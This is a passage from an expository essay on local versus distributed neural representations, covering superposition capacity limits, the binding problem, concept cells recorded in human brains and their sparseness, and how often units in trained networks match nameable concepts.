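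Choosing the directions more carefully cannot avoid this. Garg and colleagues use a table of how much each feature adds to the reading of every other feature. If the layer is too narrow, every large group of features must contain a pair that interferes strongly. There are then so many such pairs that some feature has at least 2k others interfering strongly with it. At least k of these must push its reading in the same direction, so an input with exactly those k features active will produce too large an error. The proof also covers readings whose weights differ from the feature's own direction. Adding a threshold or a similar function after the weighted sum does not help much.

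This guarantee covers every possible combination of features, including the unluckiest. In most combinations, some overlaps push a reading up and others push it down. For 100 active features in a layer of 10,000 units, the typical error is then about 0.1 instead of 1:

| Active features | Units needed if all interference adds up | Units needed if its signs are random |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
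| 100 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |

The table keeps the typical error at 0.1 and leaves out the logarithms. Vompa (2026) proved a result of this kind in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*. For any given set of active features, a width proportional to k log m is enough for weighted sums to work with high probability. Ivanitskiy and colleagues found a similar difference for on-off features read with a ReLU. Their method handles a number of active features proportional to d/log m when they are active at random, but only about √d when it must work for every combination.

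The choice between a weighted sum and a search therefore matters most when a researcher needs a guarantee for every input. A researcher who accepts occasional errors can use weighted sums to read far more features than the worst case would allow, provided that features that occur together do not interfere in the same direction. This condition may not hold in real text, because features there do not occur together at random.

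### Computing costs more than storing

A network also has to compute new features from the ones it stores. For example, a later layer might have to detect many pairs of features, with a separate output for each pair that comes on only when both features are active. Shi and colleagues report a proof by Adler and Shavit that, for certain families of tasks like this, a network of fixed depth and width d can compute at most about d²/log d outputs. Storing m outputs, when few are on, takes a width proportional only to log m.

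The number of weights limits how many outputs a layer can compute. Specifying which pair each of m outputs should detect takes about m log m bits. A layer of 1,000 units connected to another 1,000 has a million weights. If each weight could hold one bit, the weights could specify only about 63,000 outputs, far fewer than the number of feature directions that 1,000 units have room for.

Researchers have also designed networks that come close to this limit. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) describes a construction by Hänni and colleagues that alternates layers of AND operations with layers that correct errors. It lets a network of width d compute about d^(3/2) features at each step, ignoring logarithmic factors, or about 32,000 for a width of 1,000. Adler and Shavit get close to d² by applying thresholds after each stage. These results show that such networks exist, but not whether ordinary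 training finds them.

### The binding problem

The main drawback of sharing units is the binding problem. The row-and-column code has this problem for the same reason as the property code for coloured shapes. Two dots, one in column 2, row 5 and another in column 7, row 3, turn on the same four units as dots in column 2, row 3 and column 7, row 5. A conventional computer avoids this by keeping each dot's coordinates in a separate record.

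More generally, any two patterns active at once over the same units form a blend, and a different pair might form the same blend. Christoph von der Malsburg named this the superposition catastrophe in 1986. The term "superposition" is also used for storing more features than there are units, which is a different problem, although the harm from both depends on how many overlapping patterns are active at once.

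Using one unit for each combination removes the ambiguity, but it would take 25 million units to replace 5,000 column units and 5,000 row units. Another popular proposal uses timing. The units for "red" and "triangle" fire together, and those for "blue" and "square" fire together at a different moment. *Using single unit recordings in PDP and localist models* (Bowers, 2017) reports that the superposition catastrophe has been one of the main arguments for local representations.

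### Networks that had to remember several words

Bowers and three colleagues tested this argument in *Neural networks learn highly selective representations* (2014). If distributed patterns become ambiguous when several are active together, a network that must hold several words at once might learn selective units without being designed to. Martin describes the experiment in detail in *Selectivity in Neural Networks* (2021). The networks had 200 hidden units and one output unit per word. Each network learned to remember lists of one, three, five or seven words, but did not have to reproduce the order of the words.

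The experimenters measured how selective a hidden unit was for a word by subtracting its highest activation for any other word from its activation for that word. A unit that reached 0.8 for "cot" and at most 0.25 for any other word would score 0.55. They counted a unit as local if it scored above 0.5, or below −0.5 in the case of a unit that switched off for one word.

With a vocabulary of 30 words, networks learned more such units when the lists were longer and when the input patterns for different words overlapped more. In the hardest condition, individual units selectively represented an average of 21 of the 30 words. With 300 words, there were too few hidden units to give each word its own, and no unit was selective for a word. Many units instead became selective for a letter, with a clear gap between their activations for words that contained it and words that did not:

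| Words in each list | Accuracy with 300 words | Average number of letter-selective units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 |
| 3 | 95% | 6 |
| 5 | 80% | 28 |
| 7 | 20% | 28 |

The experiment supports the claim that training a network to hold several items can lead it to develop selective units. But the networks given seven-word lists still failed on most of them, despite having selective units. Martin also points out that the experimenters recorded the hidden units only while presenting single words. A unit that looked like a detector for "n" might have responded differently to the fourth word in a list.

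In a follow-up, *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information*, Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015) trained networks with 200 hidden units to recall lists of words in order. They stopped training when the networks recalled about half of the six-word lists correctly. A network trained on a vocabulary of 300 words learned 33 units that were at least slightly selective for a letter. One trained on 30 words learned none, although it recalled familiar lists about as well. Holding several words at once was therefore not enough to produce selective units.

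Bowers and colleagues think that the network with the small vocabulary resolved ambiguous blends by favouring familiar words, which would explain why it failed badly on lists of new words. When they trained a network on the same 30 words one at a time, it correctly reproduced 81% of new words, so the small vocabulary alone does not account for the failure. The network with 300 words had too many possible blends for this to work, and it recalled new words well.

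Removing the 33 letter-selective units one at a time made the network fail, on average, on about a quarter of the words that should have depended on the missing unit, and on almost none of the others. The most selective unit for "i" scored 0.99, but removing it had no effect, while removing another "i" unit that scored 0.42 made the network fail on every word containing "i". Martin concludes that the selective units worked as parts of a distributed representation. In further experiments with recurrent networks, Martin found that more pressure from the superposition catastrophe did not produce more highly selective units.

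### Binding with coarse units

There is also an older reply to the argument for local codes. O'Reilly and Busby, in *Generalizable Relational Binding from Coarse-coded Distributed Representations*, agree that binding requires some units that respond to combinations, but argue that each unit can respond to several combinations. Suppose that six units represent the colours red, green and blue and the shapes square, circle and triangle. Two objects that differ in both colour and shape are always ambiguous, as in the row-and-column code. A seventh unit, which comes on if there is a red circle, a green square or a blue triangle, is enough to resolve every such pair:

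| Two objects | Property units that are on | Seventh unit |
|---|---|---|
| Red square and green circle | red, green, square, circle | 0 |
| Red circle and green square | red, green, square, circle | 1 |
| Red square and blue triangle | red, blue, square, triangle | 1 |
| Red triangle and blue square | red, blue, square, triangle | 0 |
| Green circle and blue triangle | green, blue, circle, triangle | 1 |
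| Green triangle and blue circle | green, blue, circle, triangle | 0 |

A local code would need nine units, one for each coloured shape. The single extra unit, the seventh, works only for two objects, though. Three objects that use all the colours and shapes have six possible arrangements. The seventh unit is on for four of them and off for the other two, so telling all six apart takes more units.

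O'Reilly and Busby then tested whether a network could learn such units. Their network was given two objects on a grid of sixteen locations and answered questions about what was where, and whether one object was above, below, left or right of the other. Many of its 200 hidden units came to respond to combinations of object, location and relationship, while others responded to location or object features alone. After training on about a quarter of the possible inputs, the network answered correctly about 95% of the time when familiar objects appeared in new locations. On objects that were not in its training, its error rate stopped falling at about 15%.

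O'Reilly and Busby emphasise that 200 units handled more than 62,400 different inputs, but this overstates the saving. A local code could use one unit for each of 26 familiar objects at each of 16 locations, or 416 units, and represent any two objects by turning on two of them. It would need extra units to work out the relationships, but even so, the coarse code saves closer to half the units than to 99% of them. The network also never had to handle more than two objects at once. O'Reilly and Busby think the brain also needs selective attention, to deal with one part of a crowded scene at a time.

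The networks in the word experiments also need to represent combinations of letters, even though they have letter units. The lists "gus, diq" and "gis, duq" contain the same six letters, so perfect letter detectors would respond identically to both. A network that recalls such words correctly must also represent which letters belong together. If it has no units for whole words, it must represent this in other units or in differences between the activations of the letter units. Someone who looked only for units with clear labels would find the letters but miss how the network distinguishes the words.

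## What recordings from brains have settled

Supporters of local codes and supporters of distributed codes both cite recordings from brains. The recordings they argue about most come from the medial temporal lobe, an area on the inner side of the brain that includes the hippocampus and that people need to form new memories. Some cells there respond to almost any picture of one particular person. This looks like a local code, but an experimenter can test each cell on only about a hundred of the many thousands of things a patient knows.

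### The Jennifer Aniston cell

When drugs fail to control a patient's epilepsy, surgeons sometimes implant electrodes for a week or so to find out where the seizures start. Fine wires at the tips of the electrodes can record the activity of individual brain cells, so the patients can take part in experiments while they wait. *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) reported on eight such patients. In a first session, each patient saw about 94 pictures of famous people, buildings, animals and objects. The experimenters noted which pictures produced a response, and in a later session they showed three to eight different pictures of each of those people or things, along with some others. Every picture appeared six times, for one second each time.

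The wires picked up 993 signals. Of these, 343 came from single cells and 650 from small groups of cells that the experimenters could not tell apart, although most later discussions call them all cells. The experimenters counted the impulses each cell fired between 0.3 and 1 second after a picture appeared. They classed the cell as responding to that picture if its median count was at least two and was more than five standard deviations above the cell's average before the pictures. By this standard, 132 cells responded to at least one picture, and on average they responded to only 2.8% of the pictures they were tested on.

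The experimenters then checked whether each cell's activity separated the pictures of one person from all the other pictures better than it separated any of 99 randomly chosen sets. Of the 132 cells, 51 passed. The best-known one responded to all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston by herself, with about five impulses each, and hardly at all to the other 80 pictures, including those of her with Brad Pitt. A cell in another patient responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, and her written name. Eight of the 132 cells responded to both a particular person or thing and its written name.

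The names matter because the words "Halle Berry" look nothing like her face. Another patient mistook the Baha'i Temple for the Sydney Opera House, and one of the 650 group signals responded to both buildings and to the words "Sydney Opera". The two buildings look rather alike, so the response to the words is better evidence than the response to both buildings that the signal reflected what the patient took the building to be. *An extension of the localist representation theory* describes a later recording of a cell that responded to pictures of the television host Oprah Winfrey and to her written and spoken name. The cell also responded, more weakly, to the actress Whoopi Goldberg.

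Researchers now call these concept cells. Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not claim that each cell stands for a single person. Eight of their 51 signals responded to two different people or things, though six of those eight came from groups of cells that may have each responded to something different. The Aniston cell also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in the series *Friends*, according to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*.

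### The sampling argument

If the brain had only one cell for each concept, "the chance of finding it would be close to zero", as Quian Quiroga says in Quanta Magazine's *Concept Cells Help Your Brain Abstract Information and Build Memories* (2025). The medial temporal lobes contain about a billion cells. An experimenter who recorded from 50 of them and showed 100 pictures would have about one chance in 200,000 of finding a cell for one of the pictured concepts.

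This rules out a single cell per concept, but most supporters of local codes expect many copies of each. Suppose that a person recognises 20,000 things and that each of a billion cells responds to exactly one of them. Each thing then has 50,000 cells, but a picture of it still activates only one cell in 20,000. *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, 2006) analysed 1,425 cells from 34 sessions with about 88 pictures each. This hypothesis predicts about six responses across all the sessions, but an average of about eight cells responded in each session.

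Waydo and colleagues used these data to estimate sparseness, the fraction of all things to which a cell responds. They first treated every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then updated on how many pictures produced a response in each session. The average estimate was 0.54% with the threshold of five standard deviations and 1.2% with a threshold of three. They concluded that the true value most likely lies between 0.2% and 1%. If an adult recognises 10,000 to 30,000 things, a sparseness of 0.54% means that each cell responds to 50 to 150 of them. Each thing would activate about five million cells.

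Such a cell can easily be mistaken for a grandmother cell. If its sparseness is 0.5%, it responds to 100 of the 20,000 things the patient knows. When an experimenter tests it on 100 different things, it has a 61% chance of responding to none of them, a 30% chance of responding to exactly one, and a 9% chance of responding to more. About three quarters of the cells that respond at all will therefore seem to be specific to one thing.

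The estimate assumes that a cell either responds or doesn't, that cells and pictures are independent, and that all the recorded cells have the same sparseness. It also assumes that the cells represent objects. If they instead signal what is recent or familiar, each might respond to only a few of the several hundred things that this memory system tracks.

Two biases make the estimate too high. Patients knew the people and places in the pictures well, which probably produced extra responses, and electrodes miss cells that stay silent. In one part of the hippocampus, a common type of electrode has 120 to 140 cells within its range, but experimenters usually identify only one to five. The estimate could also be too low, because some of the unresponsive cells may have nothing to do with recognising objects. Leaving out half of them raises it from 0.54% to 0.9%. Waydo and colleagues regard their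 result as an upper bound.

### Two kinds of cell

The assumption that all cells have the same sparseness fits the data poorly. With a sparseness of 0.54%, Waydo and colleagues expected about 16 of the 42 cells in a typical session to respond to at least one picture. Only about eight did, but between them they responded to 16 pictures, close to the expected 18. A few cells responded to several pictures each, and most responded to none.

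Magyar and Collins (2014), in *Two-population model for MTL neurons*, examined this pattern in later recordings of 1,194 cells in the hippocampus, made while patients looked at about 97 pictures. They compared a model in which every cell has a sparseness of 0.26% with one that has two kinds of cell. In the second model, 6% of cells respond to 2.6% of things and the other 94% respond to only 0.1%. Their fitted values lead to these predictions:

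| Pictures that a cell responded to | Cells recorded | Prediction with one kind of cell | Prediction with two kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,019 | 928 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 113 | 235 | 113 |
| 2 | 30 | 29 | 23 |
| 3 | 17 | 2 | 16 |
| 4 or more | 15 | 0 | 18 |

The second model has two more parameters, but it improves the fit far more than the extra parameters alone would. The second model also fits well in the entorhinal cortex, which supplies much of the hippocampus's input, but not in the nearby parahippocampal cortex.

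If most cells are this selective, they might be grandmother cells after all. In *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain*, Collins and Jin argue that the 2005 recordings are compatible with this. They expect any system of grandmother cells to include a second, less selective group. According to them, the brain needs a distributed code to represent whatever the eyes might see before it can compare that with its memories. The selective cells would then indicate which memory, if any, matches.

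The recordings are compatible with grandmother cells only if undetected, silent cells are counted too. If a person recognises 10,000 to 30,000 things, a sparseness of 0.1% means that each cell responds to 10 to 30 of them on average. Collins and Jin suggest that there may be 30 times as many undetected cells as recorded ones. If the undetected cells are selective, the average falls to about one thing in 30,000, which is low enough for a grandmother cell. But nobody knows what those cells do, so the argument shows that grandmother cells are possible but gives little reason to think they exist.

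### The exchange in *Psychological Review*

The 2005 recordings revived a dispute among psychologists. Bowers's *On the biological plausibility of grandmother cells* (2009) argued that findings like these fit models with local units and count against the distributed representations in the tradition of Hinton and colleagues. He took that tradition to require dense codes, in which each item activates many units and each unit responds to unrelated items. He also held that a cell may respond to several things but "code for" only one. In the 1981 model of reading, for example, the written word "blur" partly activates the unit for "blue", but that unit still codes only for "blue".

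Plaut and McClelland replied that this view of distributed codes was too narrow. They distinguished the number of units an item activates from the similarity of the items that activate a given unit, and the two can vary independently. In rats, for example, few hippocampal cells are active at a time, but the same cell can respond to unrelated places in two similar rooms. Plaut and McClelland expect training to produce dense codes where similar inputs need similar outputs, and sparse codes where similar inputs do not need similar outputs, as with words and faces. They would therefore expect some selective cells. But because their account allows both dense and sparse codes, recordings of sparse activity can hardly count against it.

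Plaut and McClelland's second objection was that Bowers had confused where a network stores knowledge with which units become active. In the same model, the letter layer represents words in a distributed way, but the knowledge that "time" is a word lies in the connections of a single word unit. Without that unit, the model no longer treats "time" as a word. They think that Bowers's claims make sense as claims about knowledge. But an electrode records activity, and local knowledge can produce distributed activity. This objection seems logically right to me, and it limits what both sides can conclude from recordings, since finding many active cells doesn't show that the knowledge is distributed.

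They also corrected Bowers's suggestion that the 50 to 150 things that activate a cell might all be views of the same person. The sparseness estimate by Waydo and colleagues was of the proportion of distinct things that activate a cell. If a cell responded to 0.2% of these and that 0.2% was just one person, the patient could know only 500 things.

Quian Quiroga and Kreiman (2010), in *Measuring sparseness in the brain*, argued that local and distributed codes lie on one continuum and are hard to tell apart in real data, so measuring sparseness may be more sensible. They added that brain areas may use different codes, with distributed ones in the first sensory areas and sparser ones higher up.

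Sparseness depends on how it is measured, so measuring it does not end the argument. Suppose that a cell fires ten impulses for one picture and one impulse for each of 99 others. If only strong responses count, its sparseness is 1%. A common alternative, devised by Treves and Rolls, divides the square of the average response by the average of the squared responses, which gives 60%. Magyar and Collins warn that such high values may mostly reflect the weak responses. This matters when researchers compare a figure of about 33% from the monkey temporal lobe with the figures below 1% from patients.

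In Bowers, in *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, the main complaint is that critics test a theory nobody holds.

Some studies look for cells that respond to things the subject has never met, but the theory of local representation covers only familiar things. In 2017, for example, Chang and Tsao found that cells in face areas of the monkey brain each responded to a face's position along one axis of a 50-dimensional "face space", and that about 200 cells together identified a face. This is close to the direction view. But the monkeys did not know the people whose faces they saw, and Bowers is right that this leaves open how a monkey recognises a familiar face.

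Bowers gives a similar answer to the objection that nobody has a cell for each tulip or piece of toast. One cell could stand for tulips in general, while cells at lower levels represent the details of the tulip on the table. This is coherent, but it means granting that the details have a distributed code.

### People, categories and associations

Bowers describes a well-known person as a "familiar category". Coltheart (2017), in *Grandmother cells and the distinction between local and distributed representation*, objects to this usage. Coltheart uses "grandmother cell" for a cell that responds to one particular object, such as one's own car, and "gnostic unit" for a cell that responds to every member of a category, such as all cars. Both are local representations, so evidence against grandmother cells is not necessarily evidence against local representation.

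The Aniston cell also responded to Lisa Kudrow, so it was not a grandmother cell in Coltheart's sense, but it might have been a gnostic unit for the cast of *Friends*. A localist can often defend a localist interpretation in this way, by finding a category that covers everything the cell responded to. An experimenter can test that interpretation by showing the patient other members of the category. Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, describe a cell that responded to Mr. T and Dolph Lundgren, who both acted in *Rocky* films, but not to Sylvester Stallone, who played Rocky. They conclude that the cell reflects an association from the patient's experience, since a cell for the films' characters should have responded to Stallone as well.

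Such associations can form quickly. Arruda and Quian Quiroga report that cells began responding to a second, unrelated item after patients learned to pair it with the first. In about half the cases, the response to the new item came as early as the response to the old one, which suggests the cell's own tuning had changed. A label such as "Jennifer Aniston cell" may therefore become inaccurate after a single experiment.

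*Grandmother cells* recounts a study that tested whether category cells carry the information needed to sort pictures. The experimenters recorded 219 cells in the inferior temporal cortex while monkeys sorted pictures into trees and other things. From the recordings, a computer program correctly identified which kind of picture a monkey had seen 83% of the time. The program's accuracy did not change significantly without the 57 cells that responded to only one category, but it was much lower without 49 cells that responded to both categories and preferred one.

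*Grandmother cells* takes this as evidence that selective cells contribute little. However, the experimenters removed the cells from a data set, not from a monkey's brain, so the result shows what a program can do without them. Also, none of the selective cells responded to every tree, so none was a gnostic unit for trees. The study does show that the most selective cells are not always the most informative, because a cell that responds to only a few trees is silent for the rest.

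### Cells that respond to combinations

A cell's response can also depend on what the person or animal is doing. A cell has mixed selectivity if it responds to a combination of task variables, such as the picture on the screen and the question to answer about it. In an influential 2013 paper, Mattia Rigotti, Stefano Fusi and colleagues used recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys to argue that mixed selectivity makes it easier for later cells to read out the information they use.

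The argument rests on the limits of a single threshold unit. Suppose that the picture shows either a train or a biscuit, and the question is either "Brighter?" or "Bigger?". One cell comes on for the train and another for "Brighter?". A later unit that should come on when exactly one of the two is active would have to compute XOR, which no weights allow. A third cell that comes on only for the train with "Brighter?" solves the problem. The later unit can use weights of 1, 1 and −2 and a threshold of 0.5:

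| Picture | Question | Train cell | "Brighter?" cell | Combination cell | Weighted sum | Later unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train | Brighter? | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Train | Bigger? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Biscuit | Brighter? | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Biscuit | Bigger? | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A cell helps only if the two influences together have an effect that differs from the sum of their separate effects, since the later unit can add them itself.

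The benefit grows with the number of combinations. Four pictures and five questions make 20 combinations. If each cell responds to one picture or one question, the activation vectors vary in only seven dimensions. A later unit can separate any group of combinations from the rest only if the vectors vary in 19 dimensions, and cells that respond to combinations add the other 12. But if every cell responds to one combination, what the brain learns about the train during one question does not carry over to the others, which was also the drawback of the pair code for coloured shapes.

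### The same person in a different story

In *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026) recorded 3,109 cells in the medial temporal lobes of 16 patients during an experiment with four pictures and five questions. On each trial, the patient read a question such as "Bigger?", saw two pictures in turn, and chose the one that fitted the question better. The experimenters tested whether each cell's activity depended on the picture, the question, or particular combinations of the two, using a threshold that about three cells would pass by chance.

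The picture affected 597 cells and the question affected 200. Only 50 responded to particular combinations, such as a cell that became active for a train when the question was about brightness. Of the 597 picture cells, 524 showed no effect of the question. The experimenters had chosen pictures that they knew would produce responses, so the number of picture cells is a poor guide to how common they are. Comparing them with the combination cells is more informative. Combination cells exist, since 50 is far more than three, but they are rare, and across all cells the average effect of combinations was barely larger than in shuffled data. Bausch and colleagues conclude that this part of the human brain favours generalisation over cells for specific combinations. They did not record in the prefrontal cortex, so their results are not evidence against mixed selectivity there.

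*Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses* also found that cells responding to a person or place did so regardless of the story. Among these cells, 97% responded in the same way whichever story the person or place appeared in while patients were learning the stories, and all of them did during recall. Fewer than 1% of the other cells responded to a person or place in one particular story. The recordings showed which person or place a story involved, but not which story it was. AZoLifeSciences' *Neurons in the Human Brain Can Store Concepts Regardless of Context* (2025) reports that the study involved nine patients and that rats' cells, in contrast, respond very differently to the same object in different locations. If the species differ this much, recordings from rats are poor evidence about how people store concepts.

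Researchers also dispute whether some of these cells respond to appearance instead of meaning. One study reported "feature neurons" in the hippocampus and amygdala, which respond to faces that look alike. Arruda and Quian Quiroga object that the study showed each picture only once and counted anything two standard deviations above the baseline as a response. If the noise follows a bell curve, noise alone would pass that threshold about once in every 44 pictures. They also point out that the responses came after about 0.44 seconds, which is late for visual processing. These are good reasons for doubt. People who look alike may also be linked in a patient's memory, so finding out whether the cells respond to appearance or meaning will take pictures chosen to separate the two.

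### What the recordings rule out

The human recordings rule out both extremes that Feldman described. The brain cannot rely on one cell per concept, because experimenters would then almost never find a cell that responds to a concept they test. Concepts also don't all use the whole population, at least in the medial temporal lobe, where a familiar face activates perhaps one cell in 200. The recordings also contradict the claim that an observer can learn nothing from a single cell in a distributed code. If a cell responds to 100 of 20,000 things, an observer who sees it fire can narrow the possibilities from 20,000 to 100, but cannot tell which of the 100 caused the response.

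The recordings do not show whether the code is sparse and distributed, with each cell serving dozens of things, or local, with many copies of each cell, most of which stay silent during an experiment. Testing a cell directly would take thousands of different pictures, far more than a patient can view in half an hour. The recordings also do not show that the rest of the brain works like the hippocampus. Rey, Gori and colleagues, in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity*, suggest that a full memory combines concept cells with sensory details stored in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, where Arruda and Quian Quiroga expect more distributed codes.

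Recordings don't show whether the brain depends on these cells. Testing that would require switching off chosen cells in a patient and seeing what the patient could no longer recognise. In an artificial network, researchers can test every neuron on millions of inputs and remove any neuron.

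## Whether training gives single neurons nameable meanings

In the codes for coloured shapes and the localist models of reading, a person decided what each unit would stand for. Networks trained by backpropagation can also develop units that people can name, although the training does not assign meanings to units or favour nameable ones. Researchers have found such units in small networks from 1986 and in much larger ones since. How many they find depends a good deal on what they count as a match between a unit and a name.

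### Two family trees

In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) trained a network on two invented families, one English and one Italian, with twelve people in each. Their family trees have the same shape, so every English person has an Italian counterpart. The network had to learn 104 facts about how these people are related, using twelve relationships such as father, niece and aunt. For example, given "Colin" and "aunt", it should turn on the output units for Colin's two aunts.

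The network has 24 input units for people, one per person, and 12 for relationships, one per relationship. The person units connect to a group of six hidden units, and the relationship units connect to another six. Both groups feed a central layer of 12 units, which feeds a layer of six, which feeds 24 output units, one per person. Because the input code is local, the input patterns for any two people are equally different, and nothing in them indicates that Colin is English or belongs to the youngest generation.

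Hinton trained the network on 100 of the facts, going through them 1,500 times, then examined the weights from the 24 people to their six hidden units. Unit 1 mainly separated the English from the Italians. Unit 2 encoded a person's generation, with an intermediate activation for the middle one, and unit 6 encoded the branch of the family. Nobody had assigned these meanings, but they help the network find the right person. All of Colin's relatives are English, so nationality alone rules out half of the possible answers, and an aunt normally belongs to the generation above, so generation rules out more.

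The hidden layer represented people in a distributed way and nationality almost locally. Most of the other units ignored nationality, so an English person and their Italian counterpart had similar patterns, and what the network learned about one family carried over to the other. It was tested on four facts left out of training, and got all of them right in one run and three in another. This is a very small test, but a network that had only memorised its examples would have had no basis for answering.

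None of the six units encoded the first person's sex. Hinton points out that the relationship already determines the sex of the answer, since an aunt is a woman whoever her nephew or niece is. One of the six relationship units only predicted the answer's sex. If the list of relationships had included "spouse", the first person's sex would have mattered, and training would have put more pressure on the units to encode it. So the hidden units reflected what the task required, which differed somewhat from what a person would have noticed about the families.

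To make the weights easier to read, Hinton also shrank all of them by 0.2% after every change, so weights that did little to reduce the error shrank toward zero. The network could learn its facts without this, in 573 passes. The shrinking can also make the weights harder to read, because two half-sized weights have a smaller sum of squares than one full-sized weight, so two units sometimes developed nearly the same weights and shared one role. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, used the same network to show that backpropagation can find features that neither the inputs nor the outputs make explicit. The example is small, though, with few features and a perfectly regular structure.

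### Random directions and neuron axes

By 2013, researchers often named a unit in an image network after the images that activated it most. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, tried the same procedure on random directions. Each direction was a set of random weights on a layer's activations, and they collected the held-out images that gave the largest weighted sums.

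In a network that classified handwritten digits, the images that most activated one unit shared a round stroke at the bottom, and those that scored highest along one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. The researchers repeated the comparison on AlexNet, a network for recognising objects in photographs, and the images for both units and random directions again looked meaningful. They concluded that the neuron axes were no better than random directions for inspecting a layer, and that the information seemed to lie in the space as a whole. They judged the images by eye and did not score either kind of direction.

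Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, scored how well single units matched nameable concepts. They assembled images labelled for 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, objects and parts of objects, with most of the labels marked pixel by pixel. For each unit, they found the activation level that it exceeded at only 0.5% of all image locations, and highlighted the regions above that level. They then compared these regions with each concept's labelled regions using intersection over union, which is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover together. If the best concept scored above 0.04, they counted the unit as a detector for it.

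That standard is lenient, because a highlighted region and a concept that cover equal areas need to share only about 8% of each to score 0.04. But human raters gave the labels some support. In the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, people could interpret 194 of the 256 units. For these units, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of human-written labels.

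Bau and colleagues then rotated the 256 axes of this layer at random, so that each new coordinate was a mixture of all the units. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, even though the rotated layer held the same information. Smaller rotations reduced the number less.

Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and found a drop in both. They also rotated a scene network's activations, which removed most of its nameable axes, and retrained the top layers on the result. The network reached 51.7% accuracy, compared with 51.9% when they retrained the same layers without the rotation.

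### How both results could be right

The two experiments covered different amounts of each direction's behaviour. For example, a direction might give a weight of 0.8 to a unit for heads and 0.6 to a unit for lamps. If each unit's activation goes up to 10 and no image contains both objects, heads score up to 8 and lamps up to 6. Every image that scores above 6 contains a head, so someone who looks only at the top few images will report a head detector. Lamps appear only among the lower-scoring images. Zhou and colleagues found real cases like this. The top images for one rotated "head" direction looked very consistent, but over the whole data set the direction scored lower as a head detector than the best single unit did.

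The experiments also differed in what counted as a name. An observer who looks at a row of digits can make up a description to fit them, and one of the random directions got "upper straight stroke, or lower round stroke". The automatic method could only use concepts from its list, so it would miss a consistent meaning that nobody had labelled, whether it belonged to a direction or a single unit.

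The choice of layer may matter as well. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) found that units in AlexNet's hidden fully connected layers, which come after the convolutional layers, tend to respond to a variety of concepts. One unit's visualization showed a hybrid of a yellow dog and a bathtub. Neuron axes may have less of an advantage in these layers than in the layer that Bau and colleagues rotated.

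Random directions can look meaningful, as Szegedy and colleagues said, but single neurons match listed concepts more often. I give more weight to the second result because it came with a measure and a control. Still, a fifth of the distinct concepts also appeared in the random directions. The study compared neurons only with random directions, so it doesn't show whether directions that researchers learn from the data match concepts better than neurons do.

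The advantage of the neuron axes also varies with training. Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations to a standard average and spread, reduced the number of nameable units in an AlexNet while raising its accuracy from about 50.0% to 50.5%. Zhou and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation lets the network rotate its axes more easily during training. Tripling the last convolutional layer to 768 units produced many more distinct detectors, but widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 added few.

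As in the family network, what the units encoded depended on the task. A network that learned to add colour to grey images developed almost no colour detectors, since its inputs had no colour. When Zhou and colleagues took a network trained to recognise objects and retrained it to recognise scenes, 139 of the 256 units still detected the same concept. Another switched from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) later reported many units with nameable meanings, both in networks that classify images and in networks that generate them.

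### A unit for a whole class

These detectors meet a much weaker standard than the one localists in psychology have in mind. Under the strict standard in *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?* (Gale, Martin and Bowers, 2018), a hidden unit has a local code for a class only if its activations for members of that class do not overlap with its activations for anything else. If the unit turns on for the class, its weakest response to a member must exceed its strongest response to a non-member.

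They built the data themselves so that they could test every input. In the standard version, the network learned to sort 500 strings of 500 bits into ten classes of 50 strings each. Every member of a class had the same block of 50 ones, and the other bits were random. If a unit's activations ranked the 500 strings at random, the chance that all 50 members of a given class would rank highest would be about 4 × 10⁻⁷⁰, so any unit that ranks a class this way has learned something.

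Usually between none and a tenth of the hidden units passed. The number depended on the data and the training:

| Change to the standard set-up | Effect on the number of local units |
|---|---|
| Fewer examples in each class | More |
| Random removal of ones from the shared block | Fewer, and none once about 40% are gone |
| One output unit per class instead of a distributed output code | Very few left |
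| Dropping 20% of hidden units at random during training | Average falls from 18 to 16 |
| Dropping 90% | Average rises to 74 |

Local units appeared when the network could identify a class by a shortcut, in this case the shared block. Giving each class its own output unit suppressed them. Gale and colleagues suggest that a few local units are useful to a network, but that more would be of little use when the output layer already provides them. This fits the results from the AlexNet trained on scenes, which had an output unit for every kind of scene. Of its 194 interpretable units, 114 stood for objects and only 21 for scenes.

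Their explanation of the dropout result is less convincing at ordinary dropout rates. They argue that when training switches off 20% of units, a local unit survives intact 80% of the time, whereas a fully distributed code always loses a fifth of its information. But the average number of local units fell at 20% dropout and rose clearly only at rates above 50%, which few people use.

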